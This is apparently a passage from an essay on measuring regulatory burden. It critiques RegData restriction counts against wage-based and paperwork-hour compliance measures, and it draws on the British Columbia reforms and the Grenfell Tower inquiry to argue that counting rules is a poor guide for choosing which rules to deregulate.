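Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, reran both studies and attributed the conflict to their different outcome measures. Bailey and Thomas used the number of new firms, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the startup rate, which is new establishments as a share of existing ones. With the same industries and the same version of RegData, regulation had a negative association with the number of new establishments but not with the startup rate.

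Their explanation is that regulation deters the same proportion of founders in every industry. If it deters 5 percent of them, a startup rate of 4 percent would drop to 3.8 percent, and a rate of 10 percent would drop to 9.5 percent. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's equation estimates a single percentage-point drop for all industries, so Chambers and colleagues argue that it should not be expected to show a significant effect.

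That doesn't seem to be enough. In their own estimates with Goldschlag and Tabarrok's version of RegData, 10 percent more restrictions were associated with about 4 percent fewer new establishments. If the number of existing establishments had stayed the same, an average startup rate of 11 percent would have fallen by about 0.4 points. They estimated a tiny rise in the rate, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so they should have been able to detect a fall of 0.4.

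A simpler explanation is that the number of existing establishments shrank too. An industry with 1,000 establishments and 100 new ones has a startup rate of 10 percent, and so does one with 900 and 90. Chambers and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, because closures fell by almost as much as openings (3.7 percent), although the estimate for closures is imprecise. Both original studies could then be right, because faster growth in restrictions could have left industries smaller than they would otherwise have been without causing the decline in the startup rate.

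Chambers and colleagues then fitted a new equation in which the effect of regulation depends on the previous year's startup rate. This time the effect was negative in every version, and they concluded that higher regulation was associated with most of the decline in startups. But they derived the equation by assuming that Bailey and Thomas were right and that the number of existing firms was fixed, and one of their six regressions failed a standard check on the method. Their finding is weak grounds for overturning Goldschlag and Tabarrok's result.

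The estimates also vary considerably between versions of RegData. The table shows the change in the number of new establishments associated with a 10 percent increase in restrictions, calculated from Chambers and colleagues' results.

| RegData version | Industry groups | Change in new establishments | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Broad | −0.9% | No |
| 2.0 | Narrow | −0.3% | No |
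| 2.1 | Broad | −4.0% | Yes |
| 2.2 | Broad | +0.5% | No |
| 2.2 | Narrow | −1.3% | Only by a looser standard |

Chambers and colleagues describe the negative relationship as robust to the version of the data. Four of the five estimates are negative, and the results for hiring are more consistent, but the estimates range from −4 percent to +0.5 percent, which is hard to call robust. The versions differ mainly in how they assign text to industries, so an economist could get a large effect or none from the same federal code, depending on which version was available that year.

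### Why a correlation doesn't justify a deletion

Suppose Bailey and Thomas's estimate is correct, and an industry with 10,000 restrictions attracts 1,000 new firms a year. Another 1,000 restrictions would then be associated with five fewer new firms a year. The estimate is an average, so deleting 1,000 restrictions would not necessarily bring those five firms back. If 50 of the new restrictions caused the entire drop, an agency could delete the other 950 without gaining any firms.

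The correlation may also come from something other than regulation. For example, after the banking crisis of 2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation. Restrictions on lenders rose sharply while lenders were struggling for other reasons. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's equation, like Bailey and Thomas's, controls for shocks that hit every industry equally, but not for a crisis that hits one industry and then leads to new rules for it.

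Goldschlag and Tabarrok also worried about the opposite problem, that thriving industries attract regulation, which could hide any harm it does. They tested for this by looking at the regulation of an industry's suppliers and customers, since the success of restaurants is unlikely to lead lawmakers to regulate steel. Industries with more heavily regulated suppliers had more startups. They don't claim that regulation caused this, but they point out that some rules could plausibly help newcomers. For example, people may be more willing to try an unfamiliar restaurant if they know someone inspects the kitchen.

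Removing a rule may also fail to undo the effect of adding it. A factory that bought a filter ten years ago doesn't get its money back when the rule requiring it is removed. Future factories may save money, but a study of years when restrictions were mostly rising can't measure how much.

Bailey has since argued in *An Introduction to the Effect of Regulation on Employment and Wages* that different forms of regulation have different effects and need separate analysis. Ampaabeng and colleagues, who built RegData, list the relationship between regulation and economic indicators among the subjects that need more research.

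Another problem for both sides of the dispute is that the count may consistently give a trivial duty the same weight as an expensive one. To check whether errors in the count could have hidden a real effect, Goldschlag and Tabarrok compared changes over longer periods and merged industries into broader groups. Both steps should reduce random errors, and neither revealed an effect, but they would not correct a consistent error in weighting. If the count has one, the study shows that the number of restrictions doesn't explain the decline in startups, but leaves open whether the burdens they impose do.

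### Measuring hours and wages instead

Economists can check rule counts against closer measures of burden. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to estimate how many people will fill in each form and how long it will take. *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (Kalmenovitz, 2023) uses these estimates and machine learning to work out what federal paperwork costs individual companies. According to the Kenan Institute's *Up to Code*, people spent 292 billion hours on 2.24 trillion forms under 36,702 regulations from 1980 to 2020, or about eight minutes a form.

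Kalmenovitz found that companies facing higher paperwork costs had higher production and overhead costs, invested less, hired fewer people and lobbied more. The effects were strongest in companies that were short of money or whose investments would be hard to reverse. These results are more informative than a correlation with the number of restrictions, because an hour spent on a form is itself a cost to the company. The measure's main weakness is that the hours are regulators' forecasts, which nobody systematically checks afterwards. The measure also leaves out any duty that doesn't involve paperwork, such as keeping coal dust out of the air.

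In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured what companies pay people to comply with regulation. They identified 829 of the 19,636 work tasks in a government database as related to regulation, then calculated how much of each occupation's work these tasks make up, which is 34 percent for compliance officers. They applied these shares to wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces. For example, if a company employs one person at $20 an hour who does no compliance work and another at $40 who spends a quarter of the time on it, compliance accounts for $10 of every $60 in wages, or 17 percent.

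The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance between 2002 and 2014 by the narrowest definition and 3.33 percent by the broadest, which includes taxes. The national total for 2014 was between $79 billion and $289 billion, depending on the definition, the industries covered and whether equipment is included. By the narrowest definition, the total grew by about 1 percent a year in real terms, half as fast as the economy.

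The wage measure covers state and local rules as well as federal ones, and it reflects enforcement, since companies spend little on rules that nobody enforces. But it also begins with a keyword search, of job descriptions rather than regulations, from which the researchers removed false matches by hand. It leaves out reinforced walls, outside lawyers' fees and abandoned projects. Because the task descriptions come from a single edition of the database, the measure changes only when employers change whom they hire or what they pay, not when a nurse starts spending more time on forms.

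The two approaches agree fairly well. From 2002 to 2014, compliance hours implied by the wage data had a correlation of about 0.7 with agencies' paperwork estimates. This is modest support, because there are only 13 yearly figures and two series that both drift upward tend to correlate. The totals are of the same order of magnitude, with the wage data implying between 0.5 and 1.2 times the agencies' hours.

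The RegData studies suggest that small firms suffer most from regulation, but Trebbi and colleagues found that firms with around 500 employees spend the largest share of wages on compliance, a share about 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than that of the largest. Small firms benefit from exemptions, and large ones can employ specialists. Both findings could be true, because the wage measure covers only the running costs of existing firms and misses would-be founders put off by a licensing rule.

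Cost surveys give an even wider range. Surveys of manufacturers and financial firms suggest that labor accounts for most compliance spending, which supports using wages to estimate costs. But Crain and Crain (2023) estimated the total cost at $3.08 trillion for 2022, more than ten times Trebbi and colleagues' highest figure for 2014. Inflation and growth explain little of that gap. The two estimates cover different things, and a government wanting to report large savings could start from the larger one, as DOGE apparently did.

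### How well the count matches these measures

*Measuring Regulation* (Simkovic and Zhang, 2019), an earlier draft of the wage study, has the most direct comparison between the wage index and RegData, covering 2002 to 2016. Industries with more restrictions spent more of their wages on compliance, but the relationship explained only about 3 percent of the variation, a correlation of roughly 0.17. Within a single industry over time, the link was positive but barely detectable. By comparison, the wage index had a correlation of 0.42 with spending on outside lawyers.

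This probably understates the relationship. The draft index left out every occupation that spent less than 20 percent of its effort on regulation, so dozens of industries scored zero. It also covered state and local law, which counts of federal restrictions can't be expected to predict. Still, the relationship would have to be much stronger for an agency to use a count to identify the industries with the heaviest burdens.

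Trebbi and colleagues found a similar problem with state counts. The number of businesses in a state explained 62 percent of the variation in RegData totals across states but only 1 percent of the variation in the wage index. California and New York have some of the highest restriction counts, and South Dakota and Idaho some of the lowest. A governor who compares states by restriction counts is therefore partly comparing their size. The researchers have since used the wage index to study states' regulatory burdens in more detail, as they describe in ProMarket.

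Both papers also looked at what happened to the two measures when the law changed.

| Change in the law | Compliance share of wages | RegData |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas exemptions, 2005 | Fell | Rose |
| New drug manufacturing rules, 2008 | Rose | No clear difference from similar industries |
| Credit card law, 2009 | Rose | No similar effect |
| Offshore drilling rules after the 2010 oil spill | Rose | Rose, but so did the comparison industries |
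| Dodd-Frank financial law, 2010 | Rose | Rose |
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 (hospitals) | Rose | Rose |

The 2005 case matters most for deregulation. Congress exempted oil and gas producers from parts of the Safe Drinking Water Act and the Clean Water Act, among other rules. Over the next three years, the producers' spending on compliance staff fell by $56 million, while spending in the comparison industries rose by $40 million. But the number of restrictions RegData assigned to the producers rose. A government judging the reform by this count would have concluded that it had failed.

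The researchers chose these cases to test their own index, so the comparison favors that index. RegData did register the two largest laws, and Goldschlag and Tabarrok also show restrictions on banking jumping after Dodd-Frank. But RegData also showed a dramatic increase for insurance companies, which Dodd-Frank hardly affected. The count seems to respond to large additions of regulation but to miss or mismeasure smaller changes and regulatory relief. This is a serious weakness in a measure of deregulation, though it matters less for studying the history of regulatory growth.

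A better test would compare restrictions with compliance hours rule by rule. Both sets of figures are public, yet no published study appears to have matched them. McLaughlin's audit of recent rules can't provide this comparison because so few of its deregulatory rules had dollar figures. The Regulatory Review's article on cumulative impact suggests using language models to read agencies' paperwork filings, which estimate the hours each form takes and describe its benefit. The article warns that the estimates are unreliable and the descriptions may be brief. Even so, a tool that read these filings would give a reviewer some idea of how much time a form takes and why it exists.

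### A few rules account for most of the money

When federal agencies do estimate costs and benefits, a small number of rules account for most of the total. In its 2013 report to Congress, the Office of Management and Budget had both figures for only 115 rules from the previous ten fiscal years. Their estimated costs totaled $57 billion to $84 billion a year, and their estimated benefits totaled $193 billion to $800 billion a year, in 2001 dollars.

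The Environmental Protection Agency issued fewer than a third of the 115 rules, but its rules accounted for 44 to 54 percent of the costs and 58 to 80 percent of the benefits. Almost all of those benefits came from cleaner air. One 2007 rule on fine particles had estimated benefits of $19 billion to $167 billion a year and costs of about $7 billion. It accounted for between a tenth and a fifth of the benefits of all 115 rules.

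These figures are uncertain, as the ninefold range for one rule shows. They depend heavily on how many deaths fine particles cause and how much value the agency puts on preventing each one. They also omit some very large rules, because independent agencies, including most financial regulators, often estimate neither costs nor benefits. But the concentration is too strong for changing one or two assumptions to eliminate it. The savings from deregulation in 2025 were also concentrated in a few rules.

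If an agency repealed 10 of the 115 rules at random, it would have a 9 percent chance of repealing the rule on fine particles. The repeals would usually miss that rule, and the policy might look harmless. But if they included it, the public would lose up to a fifth of the total benefits. The theory of heavy-tailed errors describes this risk.

A count that weights all text equally can't pick out such a rule, but it does carry some information about importance. In Goldschlag and Tabarrok's figures, the EPA has more than twice as many restrictions as any other agency, after weighting by the industries affected. The EPA's rules do have high costs, as defenders of counting would expect, but by the government's own estimates they also have the highest benefits. An official who assumed that the agency with the most restrictions must offer the most relief would therefore start with the most beneficial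 rules.

### British Columbia's growth

British Columbia is a more direct test, because the province set out to reduce its count and succeeded. In *Regulation and Economic Growth*, Coffey and McLaughlin estimated that each 1 percent increase in the stock of regulation lowers yearly growth by 0.028 percentage points. The province cut its stock by about 36 percent, so they credit the program with raising growth by about one percentage point a year.

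One of their methods, synthetic control, compares the province with a weighted mix of places that did not have the reform. They choose the weights so that the mix follows the province's path before 2001. Any later difference between the two is an estimate of the reform's effect. They also compared changes before and after the reform with changes elsewhere. Both methods are better than noting that growth improved after 2001.

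Neither method can separate the regulatory budget from everything else that changed in the province at the same time. The government that introduced it in 2001 also cut personal income taxes by about a quarter. British Columbia exports timber, coal and gas, and world demand for raw materials grew strongly in the following years. A stand-in made from other places accounts for such influences only if they affected those places in the same way. With only one province to study, researchers can't check the result against a second case.

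One percentage point a year is also a very large effect, enough to make an economy more than 10 percent bigger over ten years. Some of British Columbia's reform was substantial, and the offsetting rule may have made officials more careful about adding requirements. But applying the same formula to Virginia's 35.7 percent reduction would also give a gain of one percentage point a year, even though much of that reduction consisted of duties moved into permits and of credits for cheaper houses. The estimate can't apply to every way of lowering a count, and it doesn't identify which of British Columbia's cuts mattered.

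The growth figures also don't measure what people lost. If a province stops inspecting something dangerous, output may rise slightly for years before an accident happens, and even a terrible accident may do too little economic damage to affect the growth rate.

### What the Grenfell inquiry found

A British public inquiry described in detail how a numerical target affected one set of safety rules. On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-story block of flats in London, spread to the outside of the building. Panels with a plastic core, added in a recent renovation, carried it up and around the tower. Seventy-two people died. The inquiry, led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024.

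From 2011, government departments that wanted to introduce a regulation had to find savings to offset its cost to business. The policy, called "one in, one out", became "one in, two out" in 2013 and later "one in, three out". These targets used estimated costs to business rather than counts of words or requirements, and no AI was involved. Cost is a much better measure of burden than a word count, but it still omits a regulation's benefits.

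English building regulations require that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". Builders rely on a guidance document, Approved Document B, to work out what this means in practice. In 2009, six people died in a fire at another London block, Lakanal House. In 2013, the coroner recommended that the government revise the guidance to make it clearer, including on fire spreading over outside walls. The government had not published the revised version when Grenfell burned.

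The inquiry found that deregulation so dominated the department's thinking that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". Civil servants felt they had to put cutting red tape first in every decision. Eric Pickles, the minister in charge from 2010 to 2015, told the inquiry that the policy had not applied to building regulations. The inquiry rejected this because documents from the time and his officials' evidence contradicted it.

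The offsetting rule helps explain the delay. Suppose stricter guidance on cladding would have cost builders £10 million a year. Under "one in, two out", the department would have had to find £20 million in savings elsewhere before it could act, however many lives the change might save. A restriction cap like Ohio's creates a similar obstacle, as does the federal ten-for-one order for rules that aren't exempt. In these cases, failing to write or update a good rule is a greater danger than deleting one. Such failures are also hard to find afterwards, because there is no repeal on record.

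Deregulation was one of many causes. The inquiry blamed decades of failure by governments and the construction industry, and found that companies selling the cladding and insulation had been systematically dishonest about fire tests. It also criticized the firms that renovated the tower, the body that managed it, and the people who should have checked the work. Some of the government's worst failures came before the targets. In 2001, a test it had commissioned showed similar panels burning violently, but the government did not publish the result or tighten the rules.

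The inquiry could question officials under oath and read their emails, which gave it evidence of how the policy affected their decisions that no regression on industry totals could provide. But it couldn't tell how much the targets added to the risk, because the department might have neglected the guidance even without the policy.

A restriction count would not have shown the danger. The duty on external walls contained one "shall" both before the targets began and on the night of the fire. The clearer guidance the coroner asked for would probably have been longer.
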